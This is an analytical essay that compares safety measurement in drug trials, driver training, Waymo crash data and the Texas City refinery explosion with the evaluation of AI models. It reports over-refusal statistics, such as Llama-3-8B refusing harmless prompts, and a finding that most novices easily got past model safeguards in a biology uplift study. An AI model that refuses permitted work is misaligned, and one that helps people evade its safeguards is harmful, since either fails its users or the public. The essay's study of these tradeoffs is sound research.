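The power of a trial is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect exists. Researchers usually recruit enough patients for 80 or 90 percent power on the main efficacy endpoint. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 40 to 50 percent, a trial with about 385 patients in each group has 80 percent power to detect the improvement. If the drug also raises the rate of liver failure from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, researchers would need about 23,500 patients in each group to detect the harm with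 the same power. Few sponsors would pay for a trial sixty times as large, and patients would wait longer for a drug that works.

A trial may therefore record no cases of a harm that the drug does cause. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". With no cases in 3,000 patients, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 cases among a million users. The same arithmetic applies to fault-injection trials without a miss and limits what failure-free operation can show about software.

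*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 300 of the 3,000 patients were over 75, the limit for that age group is 1 in 100. The rule also assumes that researchers would have noticed a case if one had occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no events to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

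### The therapeutic index

For harms that depend strongly on dose, pharmacologists use the therapeutic index, the dose that is toxic to half of subjects divided by the dose that is effective in half:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

A higher index is better. But like a safety factor based on averages, the index doesn't account for variation, so two drugs can have the same index even if patients differ much more in their response to one than to the other. In the table, ED99 is the dose that works for 99 percent of patients, and TD1 is the dose that is toxic to 1 percent.

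| | Steep dose curves | Shallow dose curves |
|---|---|---|
| ED50 | 10 | 10 |
| TD50 | 100 | 100 |
| Therapeutic index | 10 | 10 |
| ED99 | 20 | 80 |
| TD1 | 50 | 12.5 |
| TD1 / ED99 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

With the first drug, a doctor can give a dose of 20, which works for nearly everyone and is far below the dose that harms 1 percent of patients. With the second, the dose that works for 99 percent of patients would poison about 40 percent of them, if the curves follow the usual bell shape on a logarithmic scale.

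The therapeutic index depends on which toxic effect researchers choose, since a drug may cause headaches at a much lower dose than liver damage. It can't describe a harm that affects only a few percent of patients at any ordinary dose, such as the one rofecoxib caused.

### Rofecoxib

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, a painkiller meant to be easier on the stomach than older drugs such as naproxen. The older drugs block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, while rofecoxib blocks mainly COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation. Researchers attributed the older drugs' stomach damage to blocking COX-1, which is present in the gut, according to *Is rofecoxib safer than naproxen?* (2001).

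The VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. The two drugs relieved symptoms about equally well, and the benefit that the trial was designed to measure was itself a reduction in harm. GPnotebook's *VIGOR study* gives the rates per 100 patient-years:

| | Rofecoxib | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gastrointestinal events | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks | 1.67 | 0.70 |

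Kirchner, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reported the first result to family doctors. Treating 41 patients with rofecoxib instead of naproxen for a year would prevent one important gastrointestinal event. By the same calculation, treating about 103 patients would lead to one extra clotting event. That is one for every two and a half gastrointestinal events prevented, a trade-off many patients would refuse.

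The trial had no placebo group, so the excess of heart attacks in the rofecoxib group could mean that rofecoxib caused them or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The paper that reported the trial in 2000 presented the difference as a benefit of naproxen and left out three heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. In *Expression of Concern*, the journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), recalculated the results with those cases included. The count rose from 17 to 20 in the rofecoxib group and stayed at 4 in the naproxen group, a fivefold difference, although the confidence interval ran from 1.7 to 20. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

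The omission also made the problem look limited to patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, the count was 9 against 4 without the missing cases and 12 against 4 with them. A separate safety endpoint is of little use if researchers leave out some of the events. Curfman and colleagues cite a memorandum showing that at least two of the paper's authors knew about the three cases four and a half months before publication.

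A trial with a placebo group settled the question, though Merck had designed it to test whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel from coming back. According to NEJM Clinician, 3.6 percent of patients on rofecoxib and 2.0 percent of those on placebo had a clotting event within three years, and the difference emerged only in the last 18 months. A one-year trial would probably have missed it.

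Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004. Nobody had run a trial mainly to measure its danger to the heart. *Failing the Public Health* (2004), a commentary, reports that more than 80 million patients had taken the drug by the time it was withdrawn, and blames both Merck and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for failing to act on earlier warnings.

### A cardiovascular test for diabetes drugs

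The FDA soon asked for such evidence on another class of drugs. In 2007, an analysis of pooled trials suggested that the diabetes drug rosiglitazone could increase the risk of heart attack, as Mezher (2020) recounts in *FDA Revamps Safety Testing for new Type 2 Diabetes Drugs*. Regulators approve diabetes drugs mainly for lowering HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, but a drug can lower HbA1c and still damage the heart. HbA1c is a surrogate endpoint, meaning it stands in for outcomes such as blindness and kidney failure, which take years to appear.

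The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) kept HbA1c as the efficacy endpoint and added a separate test for cardiovascular harm. Companies were to divide the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events with the new drug by the rate in the control group, then calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for this risk ratio. The upper end of the interval determined what happened next:

| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
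|---|---|
| Above 1.8 | The company should run a large safety trial before applying for approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA may approve the drug but will generally require a further trial afterwards |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further cardiovascular trial |

The document was formally a set of recommendations, apart from the trial after approval, which the FDA had the legal power to require.

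The FDA's test reverses the usual burden of proof. Usually, a small trial will probably find no significant increase in harm, and its sponsor can then describe the drug as safe. Under this test, a small trial fails because its confidence interval is too wide. If a drug has no effect on the heart, researchers need about 122 cardiovascular events for a 90 percent chance of getting the interval's upper end below 1.8, and about 611 to get it below 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, 611 events take about 30,000 patient-years. The FDA therefore wanted companies to include older and sicker patients, who have more events, and to run trials for longer than the usual three to six months. It also wanted an independent committee to judge each event without knowing which treatment the patient received.

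None of the resulting trials found an increased risk of ischaemic events (those caused by blocked blood flow), although one found more hospital admissions for heart failure with the drug saxagliptin. Two newer classes of drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and GLP-1 receptor agonists, consistently reduced heart and kidney disease, which trials that measured only blood sugar could not have shown. The American College of Cardiology's *2020 FDA Guidance for Diabetes Drug Development* (2021) calls this reduction the most remarkable discovery of the programme.

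The FDA withdrew the 2008 document in March 2020. In the proposed replacement, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA drops the two limits and asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug, including several hundred patients with heart disease, several hundred with kidney disease and several hundred over 65. At an event rate of 2 percent a year, 4,000 patient-years would produce about 80 cardiovascular events. Even if an equally large control group had the same number, the upper end of the interval would be about 1.36, so a company could meet the new standard with evidence that would have failed the old limit of 1.3. The change is defensible after a decade of mostly reassuring trials, but it assumes that the next class of drugs will resemble the previous ones.

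### When benefit and harm share a mechanism

Pharmacologists call a harm off-target if it comes from a different mechanism than the drug's benefit, and on-target if the mechanism is the same. The stomach damage from older painkillers was largely off-target, because it came from blocking COX-1 while the pain relief came from blocking COX-2. Chemists could reduce the damage by designing a drug that did not block COX-1.

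Rofecoxib probably harmed the heart by blocking COX-2, the enzyme it was designed to block. The body uses COX-2 to make a substance that keeps blood vessels open and stops blood cells from clumping, so blocking the enzyme removes some protection against clots. Researchers also found cardiovascular harm with celecoxib, another COX-2 inhibitor, which suggests that the problem was not unique to rofecoxib.

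Anticoagulants are a clear example of on-target harm. They prevent strokes by making blood clot less easily, which also makes bleeding worse. In a hypothetical trial, 1,000 patients on a low dose might have 30 strokes and 10 serious bleeds in a year, while 1,000 on a high dose might have 15 strokes and 25 serious bleeds. The trial can measure strokes and bleeds separately, but doctors cannot use the dose to reduce one without increasing the other. They can still improve the balance by giving the drug only to patients at high risk of a stroke, or by switching to a newer anticoagulant that causes fewer bleeds in the brain.

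Harm from an AI system resembles a drug's on-target harm when it depends on the same ability as the benefit. If a model writes insecure code because its training data contained careless examples, its developer can correct this without making the model worse at programming. But removing an AI chemistry tutor's knowledge of poisonous gases reduces both good warnings and dangerous answers, even though testers can count them separately.

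### Harmful compliance and over-refusal

Developers usually leave such knowledge in the model and train it to refuse harmful requests. A side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also refuses harmless requests. In one case, Meta's Llama-3-8B refused to help a user create a website for debate and free speech.

Some test sets measure both outcomes. XSTest, for example, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) notes that a model that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless answer, so researchers also have to judge refusal and harm separately.

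Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both rates in 21 models with publicly available weights, most of them small or fairly old. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, another set of prompts:

| Model | Gives unsafe answers to toxic prompts | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
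| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Llama and Qwen would score about the same on a test of harmful answers alone, although Llama refuses harmless prompts 14 times as often as Qwen. Airavata does badly on both measures. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of giving harmful answers was −0.03, so the first is almost useless for predicting the second.

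A developer who changes one rate may also change the other. *OPIUM* (2026) steered a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by altering its internal activity to make it refuse more. Harmful compliance fell from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but full answers to harmless prompts fell almost as far, from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. Steering one model is like changing the dose of an anticoagulant, while comparing 21 models is like comparing different anticoagulants, some of which are better than others.

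Better methods can improve the tradeoff between safety and helpfulness. The paper's version of the technique raised the share of harmless prompts answered in full to 61.3 percent, above the original model's rate, and reduced compliance with harmful prompts to 27.5 percent. But it lost most of the safety gain from ordinary steering.

All these rates depend heavily on the prompts. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 0.16 percent of toxic prompts in the audit and 32.5 percent in the steering study, which used a different test set and different judges. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that the choice of judge made a large difference to harmful compliance but little to over-refusal. Drug trial reports describe patients in enough detail for doctors to tell whether their own patients are similar, but testers of AI models seldom know how closely their prompts resemble the requests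 a model will receive.

### The biology laboratory trial

Refusal rates also don't measure what people manage to do with the answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous exchanges, were switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

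The main endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) completed all three. The group with models had a higher success rate in growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), but chance could explain the difference. That group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 individual steps that the researchers tracked.

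The trial was much too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4 percent success with models and 18.8 percent without. At the rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the models' help is treated as the harm, this result would fail the FDA's 2008 standard for diabetes drugs, because the upper end of the interval is well above 1.8. The trial would have needed about 860 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of passing if the models made no difference.

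Computer-based tests gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices without them. The assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. Such tests are surrogate endpoints, like HbA1c, and a person can do well on them and still fail at laboratory work.

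One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on manual skill that people can't learn from text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Bad advice also contributed to the gap. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

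Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations to find where they had failed. In the group with language models, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces of DNA, and 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt. Another four used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded, and 12 did. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 percent, instead of the 21 percent that the original count implied.

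Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, so evidence about it accumulated, but the language models in the laboratory trial were already out of date when the results appeared. Better models can avoid giving bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several mistakes that earlier models made.

### What plays the part of dose

Drug researchers can lower a dose if the harm is too great. The nearest equivalent for a language model may be how much a person uses it. In the laboratory trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple dose-response relationship. This evidence is weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those in difficulty may have asked more questions. Drug researchers avoid this problem by assigning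 the dose at random. The trial in *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005), for example, compared placebo with 200 or 400 milligrams of celecoxib twice a day.

The strength of refusal training or steering is a better match for dose, since a developer can set it and it moves benefit and harm together. But it changes only the model's willingness to answer, so someone who gets past the refusals still has access to the model's full capability. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed despite the safeguards.

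Capability is the closest match to dose for the harms that matter most, because a more capable model can give more useful help to everyone. One could define a therapeutic index for a task as the capability at which a model helps half of would-be attackers succeed, divided by the capability at which it helps half of legitimate users succeed. For growing cells, the index would be close to 1, because a student and an attacker need the same help. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, introduced BioBasicsBench, which scores agents on 100 routine laboratory tasks. OpenAI treats a high score as good news for science, but a biosecurity evaluator could read it as a warning.

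When a drug has a narrow therapeutic index, doctors control who takes it and monitor them closely. AI developers can similarly reserve a model's most dangerous abilities for vetted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's cyber abilities. A trial could test whether this works by randomly assigning novices to the internet alone, the public version of a model or the unrestricted version. The difference between the two versions would show how much dangerous help the restrictions prevent, and the difference between the public version and the internet alone would show how much remains. Running the same comparison with students on ordinary coursework would show how much useful help the restrictions remove. Benefit and harm would again have separate endpoints, because researchers would measure them in different people.

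## Crash records of skilled and trained drivers

Drivers decide for themselves how to use their skill, so Leonard Evans's *Driver behavior* (2004) distinguishes performance, which is what a driver can do, from behaviour, which is what a driver does. Researchers can measure performance, such as reaction time, eyesight and control of the car, in a simulator or on a test track. They can study behaviour, such as the speed a driver chooses on the way to work, only on ordinary roads. Capability and propensity in AI models differ in the same way.

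Evans blames several misguided policies on the belief that safe driving is mainly a matter of skill. If this were true, the most skilled drivers should have the fewest crashes, and courses that improve people's driving should reduce their crashes.

### Racing drivers on ordinary roads

Williams and O'Neill (1974), in *On-the-road driving records of licensed race drivers*, studied drivers who held national competition licences from the Sports Car Club of America. They compared these drivers' records on public roads in Florida, New York and Texas with those of other drivers of the same age and sex. The racing drivers had higher rates of crashes, speeding violations, other moving violations and non-moving violations in all three states, in most cases by a considerable amount.

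A speeding ticket alone does not necessarily mean that a driver is dangerous, since a skilled driver might be able to handle the extra speed. The racing drivers' higher crash rates are harder to explain by skill. They reported driving more miles than the other drivers, but further analysis showed that mileage accounted for only part of the difference.

The comparison can't show that skill made anyone drive worse, because people who enjoy risk may be more likely to take up racing. Evans concedes that the racing drivers might have crashed even more without their training, though he thinks this unlikely. The records do show that a racing licence doesn't identify a safe driver. NHTSA was then considering a "Master Driver's License", and Williams and O'Neill thought their results cast considerable doubt on the idea.

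### Randomised trials of driver training

Researchers can remove differences in temperament between groups by assigning training at random. *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement* (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016) describes such an experiment, which NHTSA funded in DeKalb County, Georgia, between 1977 and 1981. More than 16,000 secondary school students took part. One group was offered a course of about 70 hours, which its designers considered the best that driver educators could provide. A second was offered a basic 20-hour course, and a third was offered no course and learned from parents, friends or commercial schools.

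| | 70-hour course | 20-hour course | No course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct actions in a road test | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| Students licensed within six months | 71% | 67% | 59% |
| Crashes per 100 licensed drivers in their first six months | 10.2 | 10.1 | 12.2 |
| Miles driven on the day before a survey | 21.1 | 22.8 | 24.9 |

The long course taught people to drive better, and its licensed graduates had 16 percent fewer crashes than licensed drivers in the group without a course. But the crash figures for the two courses include only students who finished them, and these students had somewhat better school grades than the control group and drove less. Dividing crashes by miles removes almost all of the long course's advantage and leaves the short course about 10 percent ahead, though the mileage comes from a telephone survey about a single day, which is a crude measure.

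Trained students also got their licences sooner, so more of them were on the road. Multiplying the share of students licensed by the crashes per licensed driver gives about 7.2 crashes per 100 students both for the long course and for no course. NHTSA's original analysis also found no significant difference in crashes per student. IIHS researchers later adjusted for grades and family background, and estimated that students assigned to the long course were 16 percent more likely to get a licence and 11 percent more likely to crash. Crashes per student is the relevant figure for a county deciding whether to fund the course, though a parent who has already decided to let a teenager drive may care about crashes per licensed driver.

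A smaller trial shows how misleading it can be to compare people who choose a course with people who don't. Farmer and Wells (2015), in *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, followed 2,976 teenagers who had just completed basic lessons in Maryland. They offered a randomly chosen half a free 90-minute course on avoiding skids, and only 16 percent of those teenagers completed it. These are the police-reported crashes per 100,000 days:

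| Group | Crash rate |
|---|---|
| Offered the course and completed it | 6.7 |
| Offered the course but did not take it | 9.1 |
| Everyone offered the course | 8.7 |
| Not offered the course | 8.6 |

Teenagers who took the course crashed about a quarter less often than those who turned it down. But if the course had caused the whole difference, the group offered the course should have had slightly fewer crashes than the group not offered it, and it didn't. More careful teenagers may have been keener to attend, and with only 12 crashes among those who did, chance may also have played a part. The trial can't rule out a benefit, however. So few teenagers took the course that even halving their crashes would have lowered the rate of the whole group offered it by only 8 percent, well within the trial's margin of error.

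Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, pooled randomised trials of courses for licensed drivers. *Strong evidence that advanced and remedial driver education does not reduce road traffic crashes* covers 24 trials, 15 of them with usable crash data. The risk of a crash with training was 0.98 times the risk without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01), so the courses prevented at most about 4 percent of crashes. The trials were of poor quality, and the reviewers found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, which would make the courses look more effective than they are.

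Twenty of the 24 trials tested remedial courses for drivers with bad records, and some courses were taught by post. The review is therefore good evidence against sending such drivers on a course but, despite the narrow interval, much weaker evidence about training in car control.

### Compulsory courses and courses people choose

Governments sometimes create a natural experiment by changing the training that every new driver must take. The training isn't assigned at random, but drivers can choose which training they get only by getting a licence earlier or later.

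Finland made skid training compulsory in 1990. Researchers sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half of whom had obtained their licences in 1989 without the course, and about three-quarters replied. The course had no effect on accidents on slippery roads. According to *The effectiveness of advanced driver training* (Beanland and Huemmer, 2021), a systematic review for New Zealand's transport agency, the course emphasised staying off slippery roads over controlling a skid because earlier studies had suggested that skid training could increase crash risk. It still made drivers more confident in their skills.

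The Dutch road-safety institute SWOV reports in *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* that compulsory skid courses in Norway, Sweden and Finland either had no effect on crash risk or increased it. According to SWOV, a short course can't make the right reactions automatic but convinces drivers that they have learned them, so they take more risks. The Finnish results only partly fit this explanation, because drivers there became more confident but didn't crash more.

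Denmark had more success with a compulsory curriculum, introduced in 1986, that taught learners to anticipate hazards as well as to control the car. Injury crashes fell about 20 percent more among drivers aged 18 and 19 than among older drivers. A survey of about 4,000 people compared drivers who had learned under the old and new curricula, adjusting for how much they drove. In their first 18 months of driving, those with the new training had 17 percent fewer crashes with other vehicles and 31 percent fewer while manoeuvring. They did not have significantly fewer single-vehicle crashes, and the two groups' crash rates did not differ after that period.

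Until 1983, Quebec required a driver training course only for 16- and 17-year-olds, so some people waited until they were 18 to get a licence. Once the province required the course at every age, waiting had no advantage, and the number of 16- and 17-year-old girls who got licences rose by 19.5 percent. Crashes in that group also increased. Their own training requirement had not changed, so the increase probably came from earlier licensing rather than anything they had learned.

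In the United States, driver training has shown the best results among learners who chose it. In Nebraska, a course replaces the required 50 hours of supervised driving, and in Oregon it reduces the requirement from 100 hours to 50. Trained drivers in both states had fewer crashes and violations. Beanland and Huemmer note that some of these drivers may also have practised for the full number of hours, and the families who chose a course may have differed in other ways.

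A later study in Quebec suggests that such differences can be large. Courses were optional by then and shortened the wait for a licence. Learners who took one to shorten the wait or get an insurance discount later had 14.8 crashes per 100 drivers, compared with 5.7 for those who took one to learn. The results from Nebraska and Oregon are therefore compatible with the training being useful, but they don't outweigh the randomised trials.

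### When skill lowers the risk

Tests of skill did predict crashes among bus and tram drivers in Helsinki. Evans describes a study in which researchers followed these drivers' crash records from 1947 to 1973. Crash rates stayed stable over long periods and correlated strongly with scores on a series of performance tests. The drivers had set routes and timetables, so they could not use extra skill to arrive early.

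Most drivers set their own pace, and Evans argues that those who become more skilled may use the skill to go faster, overtake in smaller gaps or talk on the phone, which can cancel the gain in safety. He thinks the same happened with antilock brakes, which improved braking on the test track but did not lead to fewer deaths.

The educational-testing model of ability (θ) and task difficulty (b) makes the argument more exact. With its steepness set to 1, it gives

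P(failure) = 1 − σ(θ − b)

Suppose that the gap between θ and b is 5, for a failure rate of 0.7 percent, and that training raises θ by 1. The result depends on what happens to b:

| Change in difficulty | New gap | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, as on a fixed bus route | 6 | 0.2% |
| Rises by 1 | 5 | 0.7% |
| Rises by 2 | 4 | 1.8% |

Higher speed makes crashes more frequent and more severe. Swedish data from roads with changed speed limits suggest that crashes increase with the square of average speed and fatal crashes with its fourth power. In 1974, the United States lowered its speed limits to save fuel, and average speed on rural interstates fell from 63.4 to 57.6 miles per hour. The fourth-power rule predicts a 32 percent fall in the death rate for that change, and the actual fall was 34 percent.

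Suppose a driver's skill halves every kind of crash at a given speed, but the driver goes 20 percent faster. If the rule also holds for individual drivers, this driver would have 28 percent fewer crashes (0.5 × 1.2² = 0.72) but about 4 percent more fatal ones (0.5 × 1.2⁴ = 1.04). Studies that measured the speeds of individual cars found that risk rises more steeply with speed, so a smaller increase in speed might cancel the benefit.

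None of the training studies measured how people used their new skill, so Evans's explanation remains an inference from the pattern of results. Another explanation is that skill tests are too unreliable to predict crashes. De Winter and Kovácsová report that when British researchers had candidates take the driving test twice with different examiners, the two results agreed surprisingly little. Bus drivers and teenagers also differ in ways other than whether they drive to a timetable. Still, Evans's account helps explain why Denmark did better than the skid courses, because a driver who notices hazards early can make the task easier by slowing down.

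### Crash records of automated cars

In an automated car, competence and safety largely coincide. Software that detects a cyclist sooner and predicts her path more accurately drives both better and more safely. The company that operates the car decides where and how fast it may go, so in this respect the car is more like a Helsinki bus than a private car.

Waymo, which runs taxis without human drivers in several American cities, has the most extensive public record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from reports that operators must file with NHTSA, with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with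 other vehicles at intersections (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

IIHS has since published an independent analysis, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which had not yet passed peer review when it appeared in July 2026. The main difficulty was that operators of automated cars had to report almost any contact, while human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. The researchers therefore read descriptions of 736 incidents involving automated cars and judged in each case whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They kept 22 percent, including doubtful cases.

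Of these crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, which drove about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 percent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent). The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher than the human rate, but that figure comes from two crashes.

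Waymo's cars were also 91 percent less likely to run into the back of another vehicle. This is stronger evidence of good driving than the total, because it excludes most crashes that somebody else caused.

Injury rates make Waymo's driving look safer than it is, because nobody was inside 31 of the 64 cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated this effect across all American operators. Among crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag, someone was hurt in 28 percent of those with driverless cars and 66 percent of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the first figure to 44 percent, which closed about 42 percent of the gap. Fewer injuries are a real benefit, but injuries avoided because a car was empty are not evidence of better driving.

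The size of Waymo's measured safety advantage also depends on how the human crash rate is estimated. Waymo publishes its own running comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271 million miles and showed 82 percent fewer injury crashes. For San Francisco, it uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate for unreported crashes, which raises its rate by a factor of about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most, while the IIHS study counted the whole urban area. Both methods still show a large reduction.

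Fatal crashes are too rare to support a similar conclusion. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a one in three chance of having none.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so they think the comparison mostly shows that automatic emergency braking works. Teoh and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that their benchmark reflects how people actually drive rather than how well they could. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat, but actual driving is the relevant comparison for a city deciding whether to allow Waymo's taxis, because the taxis would replace some of it.

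A company can also use better software to drive on harder roads or in worse weather rather than to lower its crash rate. So far this has not visibly erased Waymo's advantage. IIHS found crash rates 64 percent lower in a 2017 study of Waymo's predecessor at Google and 68 percent lower in the new study, although Waymo had expanded its service. But these results apply only to the places and conditions studied, and the IIHS comparison excluded interstates and freeways.

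### Who sets the difficulty for an AI agent

A general-purpose AI agent has the skill, but its user usually chooses the task. A user who trusts a new model more may give it longer tasks, access to more important systems and less supervision. Anthropic described this happening among its own staff with Claude Mythos Preview, but that is one company's observation, without a measured rate. The driving studies are also indirect evidence, because drivers use their own skill. It is therefore an inference that users in general will delegate more as agents improve, and a further inference that the added risk will outweigh the added skill.

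Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in one step out of 1,000 and people give it tasks of 10 steps. About 1 percent of tasks go wrong. The next version makes a fifth as many mistakes per step, and people respond by giving it tasks of 100 steps. About 2 percent of tasks now go wrong, even though the risk for a given amount of work has fallen by four-fifths. Whether users are worse off depends on how many tasks they delegate and how much damage each mistake does. If the longer tasks involve a company's payroll instead of its meeting notes, the lower error rate may not make up for the greater damage from each mistake.

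A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks resembles the Helsinki bus routes. It can show that one model is safer than another on the same work, but it leaves out any change in the work that people give it. An employer could measure that change with a trial like the one in DeKalb County, by randomly assigning staff to three groups:

- the old model, with tasks of their own choosing
- the new model, with tasks of their own choosing
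- the new model, with the same limits on task length and access that applied to the old one

Comparing the two groups that use the new model would show how much risk comes from the freedom to delegate more. The employer should count harm per employee as well as per task, because a count per task would not reflect an increase in the number of tasks, just as crashes per licensed driver did not reflect the extra teenagers on the road. It should also record how much useful work each group completes, since stricter limits reduce it.

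If the freedom to delegate proves dangerous, the employer can keep the old limits when it introduces a new model and relax them gradually. Serious incidents would probably be too rare for a trial of a few hundred employees to detect a difference, so the employer would also have to count smaller events, such as actions a reviewer blocked or had to reverse, and check that they rise and fall with the serious ones.

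## Incident counts and early-warning indicators in chemical plants

Serious incidents are rare, so some employers count small ones instead, but the small incidents they choose have to be related to the serious ones. BP chose the wrong ones at its refinery in Texas City, near Houston. The refinery's injury rate was about a third of the industry average when an explosion killed 15 people there on 23 March 2005.

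### How BP misread its injury rate

The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that operators restarting a unit that makes petrol components had pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded. The tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a tall stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The dead were all contractors working in or near temporary trailers, some of which stood only 121 feet from the base of the system that released the liquid.

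The refinery's figures already showed signs of trouble. Losses of containment, in which material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the range of the level instrument in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups. The plant's computers recorded this, but operators did not report it and managers did not review the records. On 15 March 2005, the refinery's business plan warned that the site would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

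BP's executives considered stepping in at the Texas City refinery but decided against it because the injury rate had improved. That rate counted a death the same as a cut that needed stitches, so it could improve in 2004 even though three people died at the refinery that year.

On the CSB's recommendation, BP appointed an outside panel under former Secretary of State James Baker, with Nancy Leveson among its members. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence that its refining processes were acceptably safe. The panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries and noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way. According to the CSB, the federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), also relied on injury rates, concentrating on sites where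 they were high and so paying less attention to rare disasters.

### Personal or process, leading or lagging

Andrew Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, draws two separate distinctions. The first is between kinds of hazard. Personal safety concerns falls, crushed fingers and vehicle accidents, which may have little to do with what a plant makes. Process safety concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases, which can kill many people at once. The second distinction is between kinds of measure. In the usual definition, a lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, while a leading indicator measures the state of protections beforehand. Each kind of hazard can have both:

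| | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Personal safety | Share of workplace safety audits done on time | Injuries per 200,000 hours worked |
| Process safety | Share of critical alarms tested on time | Fires and explosions per year |

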